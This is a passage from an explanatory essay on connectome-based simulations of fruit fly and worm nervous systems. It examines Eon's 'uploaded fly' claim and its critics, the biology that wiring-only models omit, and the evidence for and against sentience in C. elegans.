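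The simulated brain does not move the legs either. Once the forward neuron is active, a separate walking program, trained to imitate the gait of real flies, moves them. Eon compares its selected neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but Eon took the walking program, which corresponds to the engine, from elsewhere.

Vision contributes even less. The team ran the Lappalainen model on what the virtual eyes see and fed the results into the brain model, and the resulting activity lights up much of the display. Eon calls it "decorative" because it does not yet substantially influence what the fly does. The fly finds its food by taste. Looming shapes activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the team has not yet given the body an escape behaviour.

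In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), made a much bolder claim, calling the result "a real uploaded animal". He said that it needed only the connections, their strengths, their signs and the simple neuron model. According to Eon, it also needed a trained walking program and a hand-made translation between brain and body. Two days later Eon wrote that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour, and listed learning, hunger, arousal, hormones and most of the senses among the things that are missing or barely present. Andregg had already mentioned some limits, including that the fly cannot form long-term memories. He also wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously, and that it was working to give the fly a rich environment.

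The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains why many fly researchers objected. The body can already walk and groom by itself, so almost any signal that starts the right routine at the right time will make it look like a fly. A three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown similar behavior without a connectome. The essay praises the engineering and says nobody would have objected if Eon had called it the first closed loop between connectome-based brain and body models. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* also complains that the claims bypassed normal scientific checks.

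Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. The essay responds that, by this standard, Shiu's model was a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so is any other model that uses anatomical wiring.

The brain model may still contribute to the behavior in the demonstration. Shiu's experiments give some reason to think that taste and touch signals reach the right output neurons by roughly the right paths. Eon could have tested the model's contribution by repeating the demonstration with shuffled wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding, but neither of its two accounts reports such a test. Outsiders could not easily run one in March 2026 because, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released the code for the brain, which was already public in Shiu's paper, but not the code linking it to the body.

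### Other connectome-based controllers

A few weeks before Eon's video, a Chinese team had used the fly's wiring to control a simulated body more directly. They turned the brain map into an artificial neural network in which signals travel only along the fly's real connections, and trained it to move the body by imitation. Unlike Eon, they also compared the fly's wiring with alternatives. The network learned faster and performed better with the fly's wiring than with random wiring or a scrambled version in which every neuron kept its number of connections. This suggests that the fly's wiring is well suited to controlling its body. But using that wiring does not make the network's activity fly-like, because the map determined only which neurons connect, and training determined what each neuron does with its inputs.

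In *The digital sphinx*, an *eLife* paper, researchers used a worm's wiring to make a simulated fly's body walk. They connected the fly's sense of its own posture to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a decoder to turn the worm's motor output into leg movements. One reviewer read the paper as a deliberate attempt to show that Eon's claims were trivial. Fly wiring may still make the learning easier, but a sufficiently flexible decoder can produce good walking from almost any wiring.

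For this reason, models that need no trained walking program are more informative. John Tuthill's group at the University of Washington simulated the nerve cord from its connectome to find out where the rhythm of walking comes from. By removing neurons one after another, they found a circuit of only three neurons, two excitatory and one inhibitory, that produces a rhythm by itself. The simulations also predicted that one type of descending neuron would set the legs moving rhythmically, and this happened when the researchers activated those neurons with light in living flies. This work covers part of the stage for which Eon used a borrowed program, but a rhythm in motor neurons is not enough to carry a fly over uneven ground.

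### The game demos of September 2026

Mineault called the nerve cord in the male map a potential game changer for anyone who wants a simulated brain to control a virtual body. The programmers who rushed to use the map mostly connected it to video games instead. In the basic setup of the Doom project, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program converts the resulting activity into key presses. In a video of developer Jessica Paquette's similar project for Super Mario 64, Mario jumps and repeatedly bumps into walls.

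A fly has no neurons for firing a shotgun, so a programmer who connects a fly brain model to a shooting game has to decide which neural activity means "shoot". If that conversion is fixed and arbitrary, there is little reason to expect the model to play well. If the programmer trains the conversion, any skill may come from the trained conversion rather than from the simulated brain.

This second problem is why Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in some of the projects. Some add a trained program on top of the network, while others adjust the network itself by backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks. Backpropagation works backwards from each error to change the connections that contributed to it. Training a network this way for a game gives its connections strengths that suit the game, whatever they were in the fly. The overtrained Beat Saber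 player makes little use of its visual input, because the notes in a track always arrive in the same order and a system can learn the sequence of moves.

Few of these projects come as close to a fly as Shiu's model, which was untrained and responded only to tastes and touches. Mineault considers it an open research problem to get a complete loop from sensation to movement working in an intact connectome, but he thinks the hobbyists' experiments with more realistic learning may yet produce some real science.

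## What does a model built from wiring alone leave out?

The brain model behind Eon's demonstration consists only of a table of signed synapse counts and one set of electrical properties that all the neurons share. In *A connectome is not enough*, Scheffer and Meinertzhagen (2021) listed at least 15 areas that would still need work after scientists finished the fly's connectome. They rated understanding of several as low at the time, including neuromodulators, changes in synapses, and non-neuronal brain cells. Researchers have since finished the connectome, but whole-brain models still omit most of the areas on that list.

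### The missing parts

Electron microscope images do not show which receptors a synapse has, and these help determine whether it excites or inhibits, how strongly, and for how long. Modellers therefore rely on synapse counts and software's predictions of the transmitter, and a wrong prediction can reverse a cell's effect in the model. In a living fly, two cells called APL inhibit the Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode odours, by releasing the transmitter GABA. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. In that model, APL excites the Kenyon cells because the software predicts that it releases acetylcholine.

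Cell shape and ion channels also affect how a neuron responds. Each neuron in these fly models is a point with a single voltage, so it makes no difference where on the cell a signal arrives, though in real neurons it can matter a lot. The T5 cells, which detect motion in one direction, need to respond differently at the base and the tip of their branches, yet their main inputs all seem to use the same transmitter. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen think the most likely explanation is that the cells have different receptors in different places. A point has no base or tip, so a point model has to detect the direction of motion some other way.

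Gap junctions are hard to see in the images that researchers use to map a fly's wiring. When something looms over a fly, a descending neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump. It acts on the motor neuron for the jump partly through gap junctions, and the map contains only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons, 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. When Minnick and colleagues made the giant fibre fire in their model, the motor neuron did not fire. It responded after they added, by hand, a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

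Neuromodulators can act on cells that have no synapse with the cell releasing them. In the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning, dopamine affects synapses within about two micrometres of where it is released. The neuropeptide SIFamide, which affects sleep and sexual behaviour, seems to come from only four neurons, but its receptors are found all over the brain. Hormones travel through the whole body, so a recent meal or mating can change how the brain responds to a smell.

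Experience changes synapses, a process called plasticity. Adriane Otopalik, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that change with experience is "what makes a brain a brain". When a fly learns that an odour predicts punishment, for example, certain synapses in its mushroom body weaken. A model with fixed synapses would react to the hundredth punishment exactly as it did to the first.

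Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Among other things, they clear away transmitters, neuromodulators and hormones, which affects how long a chemical signal lasts. One layer of the fly's visual system has six types of glia, about half its number of neuron types. Many neurons also form synapses onto glia, and researchers don't understand well what these synapses do.

Hunger, arousal and mating state depend on several of these mechanisms. The descending neuron DNp09 makes a living fly run or freeze, depending on the fly's state. In Minnick and colleagues' model, DNp09 produced almost no leg activity when the rest of the network was silent. When they gave every neuron weak random input, DNp09 reduced leg activity, which is compatible with freezing.

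The body supplies information as well as carrying out commands. Minnick and colleagues placed their model in a simulated body and had it search for odours among obstacles. It reached 95% of the sources, but only 2% when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off.

### Testing the worm's wiring against the worm

The best test so far of whether these omissions matter was done in the worm. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated its head neurons one at a time and compared the responses with those predicted from its wiring.

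Researchers engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, and held the animals still but awake under a microscope. In sessions of up to 40 minutes, a laser activated one neuron every 30 seconds, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, while the microscope recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they recorded 186 of the 188 head neurons and measured responses for 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

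In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Directly wired neurons were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart. But many directly wired pairs passed a separate statistical test for having no effect, so a synapse on the map did not guarantee a measurable response.

A signal can also reach a neuron by indirect routes, so the team could not simply compare responses with synapse counts. They built a model that used the known connections, signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing, and calculated how activity would spread along every path. Pairs for which the model predicted a strong response did tend to respond more strongly. Overall, though, the match was poor. They measured it with

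$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is a measured response, $\hat{y}$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average of all the measured responses. Perfect predictions would give 1. Guessing the average for every pair would give 0. The model's score was below 0, so it did worse than that guess.

The team tested whether the model had the right connections but the wrong strengths. They adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding any connection missing from the map. The match improved but remained poor.

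They then tested 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*, which disrupts the release of neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. Fewer pairs of neurons affected each other in these worms, and the wiring predicted their responses somewhat better. A neuron called RID shows why. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when the team stimulated it. The wiring model had predicted that three types of neuron would not respond, but they responded strongly in normal worms, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. Across the head, the team found 53 pairs of neurons that affected each other in normal worms but not in mutants, which makes them candidates for communication entirely outside the wiring. Some signals of this kind took effect in less than a second, so neuropeptides seem to work like ordinary transmitters here, in addition to the slow background adjustment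 of circuits that biologists often associate with them.

The engineered worms crawled at 0.03 millimetres a second or less, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Randi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mismatch may also come from wrong assumptions in the wiring model. Those assumptions cannot explain the wired pairs that showed no effect or the responses to RID, because the team measured these directly. It is less clear how far the result extends to other animals, because neuropeptides have to diffuse to their targets, which is easier in a worm a millimetre long than in a large brain.

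### A second map of the worm

The atlas recorded the effects of chemical signals without identifying most of the chemicals. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) started with one class of chemicals, neuropeptides, and worked out which neurons could use them to signal to which others.

The team started with a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible neuropeptide-receptor combinations and kept those that reacted at low concentrations. This left 92 pairs of genes, one for the neuropeptide and one for its receptor. Gene-expression data showed which neurons make each neuropeptide and receptor. The team then drew a connection wherever one neuron makes a neuropeptide, another has its receptor, and their branches are close enough for the signal to cross.

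A map of neuropeptide signaling in the worm C. elegans contains 34% of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5% in the wiring diagram. That figure uses the stricter of the map's two main rules for how far neuropeptides can travel. Only about 5% of the neuropeptide connections join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. One type of neuron, called CAN, has no chemical synapses, so it looks almost isolated in the wiring diagram. But it exchanges neuropeptide signals with much of the nervous system.

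The map shows which signals are possible, but not how often neurons use them or what effect they have, so the 34% is not a count of active connections. Still, the map matches the atlas in places. Gene-expression data had suggested that the AVD neurons would be a hub of neuropeptide signalling, and these neurons appeared often among Randi's 53 pairs.

### Many solutions for one map

A modeller who has only the wiring has to choose values for everything else, and different choices can work equally well. Suppose neuron A excites neurons C and D with 10 synapses each, and C and D each excite neuron B with 10 synapses. Let $r_A$ be A's firing rate, and let $g_C$ and $g_D$ be the unknown sensitivities of C and D. Then C fires at $10\,g_C\,r_A$ and D at $10\,g_D\,r_A$, and B receives

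$$10 \times 10\,g_C\,r_A + 10 \times 10\,g_D\,r_A = 100\,(g_C + g_D)\,r_A.$$

If the animal's behaviour requires B to receive an input of $10\,r_A$, any sensitivities of C and D that add up to 0.1 will produce it. C could supply all of B's input while D stays silent, or the other way round. The wiring and the behaviour are the same in both cases, but the internal activity is different. Recording C alone would be enough to determine both sensitivities, because they must add up to 0.1.

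In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the same problem in larger networks. One simulated network, the "teacher", stood in for a real brain. A second network, the "student", had the teacher's wiring but not its settings for individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the others. They tried this with several networks, including two based on real fly wiring, one from a circuit that controls movement in larvae and one from a circuit that tracks heading in adults.

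Given recordings from only a small number of neurons, the student predicted the rest well above chance, but it failed without the wiring. The number of recordings it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. If the activity of a thousand neurons rises and falls together, there is only one pattern, and a few recordings might be enough. This is encouraging for fly modellers, because nobody can yet record all of a fly's neurons at once. But a whole brain, which controls vision, walking, courtship and feeding, presumably has many more patterns than a single circuit and so would need more recordings.

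The teacher and student also followed the same kind of equations and had no connections beyond the map. A model of a real brain lacks those advantages. The worm model that Randi and colleagues fitted to real responses had the correct wiring and plenty of data but still did not fully match those responses, probably in part because neuropeptides carry signals that no setting of the wired connections can reproduce.

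Two recent models of smell illustrate the parameter problem. Minnick and colleagues first ran the fly's odour pathway exactly as the map and transmitter predictions describe it. Any odour made about 68% of the Kenyon cells fire, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. They traced most of the excess to a group of excitatory cells in the antennal lobe, the first stage of smell processing, and cut those cells' output onto the next stage to 15% of its predicted strength. Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, had a similar problem with a different fly's map and solved it by making the excitatory cells inhibitory and multiplying a later set of connections by eight. In both adjusted models, a typical odour activates a realistic share of Kenyon cells, but the same kind of cell excites its neighbours in one and inhibits them in the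 other, so at most one can be right about how the fly does this.

### Where wiring is enough

Defenders of connectome-based models can point out that models with crude neurons and real wiring have made correct predictions, as Shiu's did for feeding and grooming. Those predictions should have failed if the missing biology were essential everywhere. Another good example is the motion-vision model that Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) describe in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, although they had to train it on a task.

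Minnick and colleagues tested the limits of this success. They gave their network of 172,433 neurons the same constants as Shiu's model, with no further tuning, and tried 15 pathways whose roles in living flies are already known. They set the standard for success before each test and repeated the test on a scrambled network in which every neuron kept its number of connections. Seven pathways passed. Sugar activated the neuron that extends the mouthparts, and bitter suppressed that response. Looming shapes activated the giant fibre, and a neuron type that triggers grooming activated the front legs. Four pathways failed, and the other four gave mixed results, with some working only after the team added a gap junction or background activity.

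The successful pathways were mostly short routes from a sense organ or command neuron to a known target. Pathways that supplied at least 2% of the target's input could activate it if the team stimulated them strongly enough, but those that supplied 0.03% or less could not. The successes also depended partly on the rest of the brain being quiet. When the team gave every neuron random input averaging just two pulses a second, the sugar response fell below the passing mark. Real brains are never silent, so this is a serious limitation. The steering neurons passed their test outside the body, but the extra leg activity they produced turns the simulated body in the opposite direction from a real fly.

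Overall, the evidence supports defenders of wiring-only models on fast reactions in fairly direct circuits, but much less on anything that depends on the state of the whole brain.

### Why the missing chemistry matters for feeling

Much of what these models omit is closely tied to feelings in animals that certainly have them, though a missing part does not prove that a model lacks feelings. Doctors can relieve the nausea caused by chemotherapy, which is plainly a bad feeling, with a drug that blocks the receptor for a neuropeptide called substance P. They treat insomnia by blocking the receptors for another neuropeptide, orexin. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues note that neuropeptide systems help to control feeding, sleep, arousal and learning across the animal kingdom, and that many of the worm's neuropeptides and receptors have clear human counterparts. A model of the wiring alone therefore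 omits the systems one would most want to include if worms or flies do have moods, though this doesn't show that worms feel nausea or anything else.

Wiring may be enough to make an animal pull away from a hot surface in a fraction of a second. But an injured animal may also stay wary for hours, guard the wound or avoid the place where it was hurt. These responses require something in the nervous system to change and stay changed, such as the level of a chemical or the strength of some synapses. Shiu's model includes neither kind of change. Ongoing activity could also preserve a state after a stimulus ends, and Minnick's untuned odour network did keep firing after the odour had gone. But this was a fault in the model, which behaved much the same way whatever the odour was.

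A neuromodulator may matter only because of how it changes neurons' activity. If so, a richer model could include what today's models lack by representing it with some extra numbers. If living chemistry is itself essential to experience, as some theories hold, those numbers would not replace the missing chemistry. Either way, the omissions are a reason to doubt that current models capture whatever makes a fly sentient, if it is.

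### Adding modulators and learning

A simple way to add a neuromodulator is to track its concentration $m$, which rises when certain neurons fire and falls as the brain clears it away:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \sum_j \rho_j\, r_j - \frac{m}{\tau}.$$

Here $r_j$ is the firing rate of neuron $j$, $\rho_j$ is how much of the chemical it releases, and $\tau$ is how long the chemical lingers. The concentration can make a receiving neuron more or less sensitive, by an amount that depends on its receptors. The connectome contains none of these numbers. A modeller would need them for every chemical, as well as a way to combine the chemicals' effects, which may not simply add. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen count hundreds of known and potential neuromodulators, with tens of thousands of possible interactions.

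To check such a model, researchers would need to record neurons while deliberately disturbing them, as Randi and colleagues did. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, passively recording a brain's activity is often not enough to determine a model's settings. They recommend measuring wiring, molecules and activity in the same individual animals.

For now, worm modellers have used the atlas more than the neuropeptide map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a small circuit involved in movement and compares a simulated version of Randi's experiment with the real one. The simulations in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still include no signalling outside the wiring.

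Fly modellers have gone further with plasticity. Asis started from Shiu's model and allowed 18,674 connections to change, all of them running from Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons. Each time he paired an odour with punishment, a connection lost

$$\eta \times e \times d \times w_0$$

of its strength, where $e$ is the Kenyon cell's firing rate, $d$ is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, $w_0$ is the original strength and $\eta$ is a constant, 0.000005. If a Kenyon cell fired 50 times a second and the dopamine neurons 100 times a second, the connection would lose 2.5% of its original strength in one pairing. After 30 pairings, the response of the output neurons that favour approaching the odour had fallen from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3. Responses to odours he had not paired with punishment changed little, and when he switched the learning rule off, almost nothing happened.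 The trained model could then learn about a second odour without losing most of what it had learned about the first.

Asis carefully separates what comes from the wiring from what he added, which includes the learning rule, its constant and the changes to the smell pathway. Some results also depended on whether he ignored connections with fewer than five synapses. When he ignored them, learning a second odour weakened the memory of the first more than an equal pause did, but when he included them, it weakened the memory less than the pause did. The five runs of each test all use the same simulated brain and differ only in random noise.

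Minnick and colleagues added the same kind of weakening to their model while its body searched for food. The simulated fly began to avoid an odour it had previously approached, though the learning was specific to that odour only after they corrected the smell pathway. Asis also lists four public software projects from 2026 that add learning to fly models, but none has yet produced a written study.

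These are advances on fixed wiring, but dopamine does far less in Asis's model than in a fly. It changes only one set of connections and acts equally on all those that favour approach, whereas a living mushroom body has separate compartments with their own learning rules. The model has no hunger to make a food odour more attractive. It also has no sensors for pain or electric shock, so Asis delivers the punishment by directly activating 12 dopamine neurons.

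## Is the worm C. elegans sentient?

The case for moral concern about a simulated worm starts with whether the living worm is sentient. Biologists agree that *C. elegans* detects harm and moves away from it, but most of the evidence that it feels anything has a simpler explanation.

### Reactions to harm

The worm has neurons that specialise in detecting harm. The best known are a pair called ASH, which trigger a retreat in response to repellent chemicals and solutions concentrated enough to dry the worm out. Other neurons respond to gentle or harsh touch. This is clear evidence of nociception, though not of pain.

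The worm's reactions also change with experience. If someone taps its dish repeatedly, the worm backs away less each time (habituation). A harmful stimulus can make it more easily repelled by other things for a while (sensitisation). Worms learn associations too. According to *Antagonistic regulation of salt and sugar chemotaxis plasticity*, they initially prefer the smell of one disease-causing bacterium to that of harmless bacteria, but learn to avoid it after exposure to the pathogen.

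Simple learning is weak evidence of sentience. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) points out that a single neuron taken from a sea slug can learn to fire more after a reward. He would give more weight to harder tasks, such as linking a cue to an outcome that comes after a delay, because some evidence suggests that people need consciousness for these.

Some of the worm's states last much longer than a reflex. On a lawn of bacteria, worms switch between roaming over long distances and dwelling in one small area, and they sleep before each moult. Serotonin affects both roaming and how much risk a worm takes. In *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, a gut infection overrides hungry worms' usual tendency to take more risks. This looks a little like a sick animal becoming more cautious. But serotonin also helps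 move food through the human gut, so its presence is not evidence that the worm has moods.

### Running from an electric shock

The boldest claim about worm emotion comes from Koutarou Kimura's laboratory at Nagoya City University. In *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, Tee, Young and colleagues (2023) put worms on a small patch of food, four to a dish, and applied an alternating current. At 30 volts across a 6-centimetre gap, the worms' average speed rose from about 0.1 millimetres a second to between 0.2 and 0.3. A 5-second shock kept them moving fast for about a minute and a half. At 75 volts, most worms slowed during the shock and sped up when it stopped. After 45 seconds at that voltage, they stayed fast for more than two minutes.

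The team ruled out heat and simple muscle twitching as explanations for the worms' response to electric shock. A 5-second shock did not measurably warm the dish. Suppressing a particular calcium channel in the worms' neurons weakened the response, and restoring the channel only in the muscles of mutant worms did not bring the response back. Worms that could not process neuropeptides properly ran for much longer after the shock, which suggests that neuropeptides normally help to end the response. Worms that could not make dopamine or serotonin behaved almost normally.

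Tee and colleagues suggest that the response may be a form of emotion, possibly similar to fear. They use a framework by the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs, in which an emotional state outlasts its cause, grows with the cause's strength, is positive or negative, and affects how the animal responds to other things.

The evidence that the state outlasts the shock is strong, but the evidence that it grows with the shock is mixed. The higher voltage made worms run for longer afterward, yet a full minute at that voltage did not increase their speed. The team argues that the state is negative because shocked worms ran just as fast across food, which normally slows them down. They also use this result to suggest that the state affects responses to other things. But a worm stuck in a fast-running routine would run across food without slowing whether or not it felt anything bad.

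The study's preprint was titled *Electric shock causes a fear-like persistent behavioral response in the nematode*, and the published version replaced "fear-like" with "fleeing-like". *Tracking AC Electric Stimulation–Induced Persistent Locomotion Behavior in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (Nakasone, Hanabaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as reliable, but it comes from the same laboratory, so it is not an independent replication.

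### Morphine

Worms have a receptor, NPR-17, that resembles the opioid receptors of mammals. Morphine, which relieves pain in people, makes worms withdraw less from harmful stimuli, and this effect depends on NPR-17. But a drug could have this effect on an animal that feels nothing, by making its nociceptive neurons less responsive.

It would be more telling if worms sought out the drug. Ide, Kunitomo and colleagues (2022), in *Caenorhabditis Elegans Exhibits Morphine Addiction-like Behavior via the Opioid-like Receptor NPR-17*, kept worms for an hour on a plate that contained one of two salts and drops of morphine. They then moved the worms to the middle of a new plate, with the two salts at opposite ends and no morphine. After 90 minutes they counted the worms near each salt and calculated

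$$\frac{\text{worms near the paired salt} - \text{worms near the other salt}}{\text{all worms on the plate}}.$$

Worms given no morphine avoided the salt from the first plate. That plate had no food, so they had learned to associate the salt with hunger. Morphine reduced this avoidance, and higher doses generally reduced it more. Naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, cancelled the effect. Worms without a working NPR-17 gene did not respond to morphine in this test, though they still responded to nicotine and the stimulant methylphenidate.

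The experiment resembles a standard test in which rodents come to prefer a place where they have received a drug. However, morphine may have made hunger less bad, or weakened what the worms learned about hunger, without being attractive in itself. Morphine does affect how worms respond to hunger. In *An opioid-like system regulating feeding behavior in C. elegans*, it made starved worms pump food faster, again through NPR-17.

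Another result from Ide and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They raised worms on morphine for four days, then paired a salt with naloxone, which causes withdrawal symptoms in morphine-dependent rodents. These worms avoided the salt more than worms not given naloxone, but worms lacking the gene for NPR-17 showed no such increase. However, the difference was significant only after the researchers subtracted the scores of control worms tested at the same time, and they tried only one dose. They also did not restore the missing gene to check that its loss was responsible. None of the worms was injured, so the experiment did not test whether they would seek relief from pain.

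### Weighing food against danger

Some of the most influential evidence about sentience in crabs and insects comes from how they trade off food against danger. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that pleasure and pain let animals compare very different things, such as a cold tunnel and a sweet drink, on a single scale. On this view, an animal that tolerates steadily more cold as the drink gets sweeter probably feels both the cold and the sweetness.

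Ghosh, Sanders and Hong (2016), in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, put worms inside a ring of concentrated fructose, which could dry them out, with a food odour beyond it. Worms that have not eaten for a few hours are more likely to cross such a barrier. According to Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, worms also cross more often when the odour is stronger or the barrier is weaker, and past encounters with harmful stimuli change their choices. *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli* reports that hungry worms stop avoiding a repellent pheromone when it is mixed with food extract.

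Some philosophers and scientists conclude that trade-offs are poor evidence of sentience. According to Weir's *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, Elizabeth Irvine argued in 2020 that the worm's nervous system is too simple for consciousness, so trade-offs must be a faulty test. Oressia Zalucki and colleagues at the University of Queensland used earlier experiments to trace one trade-off, between food and the repellent octanol, to a circuit of two sensory neurons and three interneurons. Similarly organised circuits in the spinal cords of mammals control the stretch reflex without consciousness.

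Birch also gives little weight to the worm's trade-offs. He thinks crabs and bees plausibly represent what they stand to gain or lose. In one experiment, bumblebees chose between a hot feeder and a cooler one before landing on either, so they must have relied on what they had learned. But he thinks the worm's behaviour is most likely due to a single inhibitory synapse through which hunger makes the worm less sensitive to threats.

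Ghosh and colleagues describe a more complicated mechanism. The food odour and the threat both influence an interneuron called RIM, which helps to control whether the worm moves forwards or backwards. RIM also releases a chemical that reaches the threat-detecting neurons without passing through a synapse and makes them more sensitive. Hunger weakens this signal, so the worm becomes bolder. Other experiments suggest that an insulin-like hormone from the gut also contributes. The worm combines several kinds of information, but this mechanism does not require it to represent a danger or reward that it is not currently sensing.

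Finding a short neural circuit behind a behaviour removes a reason to believe that the animal is sentient, but it is not evidence that the animal lacks sentience. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the tap triggers a reflex in the spinal cord, and the patient also feels it through other neurons. To show that worms feel nothing, sceptics would need an argument about the rest of the worm's nervous system.

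### Does the worm have a model of the world?

The philosopher Colin Klein and the neuroscientist Andrew Barron argued in 2016 that the most basic kind of experience arises when a brain combines information about the body and its surroundings into a single model of the animal moving through space. The midbrain does this in vertebrates, and they argue that parts of the insect brain do the same job. The central complex of a fly's brain, for example, keeps track of which way the fly is facing. Klein and Barron think nematodes have no comparable model. Birch agrees that the worm's behaviour seems to depend on immediate stimuli.

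The worm has some features that may matter for sentience. Birch notes that around 185 of its neurons form a ring in the head, which combines information from several senses and shows activity patterns that spread across the whole brain. *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis* (Haley and Chalasani, 2024) describes foraging decisions that combine past experience with present sensations and internal state. But past experience could influence a worm simply by making some of its neurons more or less sensitive, which would be very different from having a map of where food used to be.

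Klein and Barron's argument about nematodes also needs a stronger premise than their argument about insects. If an integrated model is enough for experience, an insect that has one is conscious. But a worm without one could still be conscious unless such a model is also necessary. Many scientists reject the midbrain theory. Brian Key, who worked with Zalucki on the worm circuit, thinks sentience requires structures like those in the mammalian cortex, which would rule out fish and insects as well as worms.

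The worm literature lacks evidence of some important markers of sentience. Hermit crabs tend their wounds after small electric shocks, but there is no comparable evidence for nematodes. A worm has no limbs to rub or cover an injury, so its failure to do so would be weak evidence that it feels no pain. Researchers would have to look for something a worm could do, such as keeping an injured side away from contact. There is also no good evidence that injured worms value painkillers more than healthy worms do. Birch is "quite sceptical" that worms meet any of the pain criteria he and his colleagues developed, apart from having nociceptors.

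### Are 302 neurons too few?

Nobody knows whether sentience requires a minimum number of neurons, or what that minimum would be, so having only 302 neurons doesn't rule out sentience in C. elegans, though such a small number makes it seem unlikely. Irvine's argument also risks being circular. If the main reason to reject a marker is that worms pass the test, and the main reason to think that worms are not conscious is their neuron count, then the argument depends entirely on the neuron count.

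A single worm neuron can also do a computation that would take several artificial neurons in most simulations. To steer towards an odour, the worm swings its head from side to side and compares the strength of the smell with the position of its head. Birch describes how one interneuron does this. One part of its axon tracks the head's position, another tracks the odour, and the cell combines the two. The worm may therefore process far more information than a network of 302 simple units.

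Complex processing inside cells supports worm sentience less than it first appears to. If one cell can integrate information or learn from rewards, these abilities are not good evidence of sentience in a whole animal. Bacteria, which have no neurons, also combine information about nutrients and repellents as they swim. Anyone who thinks such processing makes a worm sentient has to explain why it does not make a bacterium sentient, or accept that it does.

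A large number of neurons does not guarantee consciousness either. The human cerebellum contains tens of billions of neurons, and much of its work, such as adjusting posture, happens unconsciously. Lab-grown clumps of human brain tissue can contain about a million neurons, thousands of times as many as a worm has. A nervous system's organisation probably matters more than its size. Size still has some bearing on the question, because having only 302 neurons limits how many things a worm can track at once. If sentience needs a detailed model of the body and its surroundings, the worm may have too few neurons to run one.

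### Choosing a starting point

When the evidence is this weak, a lot depends on one's starting assumptions. Kristin Andrews, a philosopher who studies animal minds, has argued that scientists should assume that all animals are conscious and then investigate how. She presents this as a better way to do science, not as an ethical precaution. Her *What is it like to be a crab?* criticises the field's focus on complex mammalian brains. Closer To Truth's *Andrews's Consciousness Without Complex Brains* calls this an "N = 1" bias, meaning that researchers generalise about consciousness from a single kind of case. Andrews also argues that wherever scientists have looked carefully for markers of consciousness, they have found some, even in *C. elegans*.

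Sceptics such as Irvine and Zalucki draw the opposite conclusion from the same findings. They argue that a test is too easy if even a worm with a five-neuron circuit passes it. Andrews's proposal does not settle which conclusion is right. It also covers animals such as sponges, which have no neurons, and it is hard to see why the line should fall between animals and other organisms.

Another objection is that researchers may be unable to discover that the assumption is wrong. *Can a marker approach exclude?* describes a disagreement about whether markers can ever show that an animal is not conscious, or only that it is. If they can only show that it is, a researcher who starts from Andrews's assumption could never have a reason to drop it. Irina Mikhalevich would instead start with whichever hypothesis has the most evidence behind it, and Mike Dacey thinks that no hypothesis should be the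 default. Andrews's assumption is also only about consciousness, and a worm could be conscious without being sentient.

Anyone who puts a probability on worm sentience has to choose a starting point as well. They then have to judge how much more likely each marker is in a sentient animal than in one that is not sentient. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \frac{P(\text{marker} \mid \text{sentient})}{P(\text{marker} \mid \text{not sentient})}.$$

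Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability that C. elegans is sentient, or odds of 1 to 19, and counts three independent markers, each twice as likely in a sentient animal as in a non-sentient one. The odds become 8 to 19, or about 30%. Someone who starts at 50% and counts the same markers ends up at about 89%. The difference comes from the starting point. The ratio of 2 may also be too high. Almost any animal has to retreat from harm and take more risks when starving to survive, so these behaviours should be common whether or not the animal feels anything.

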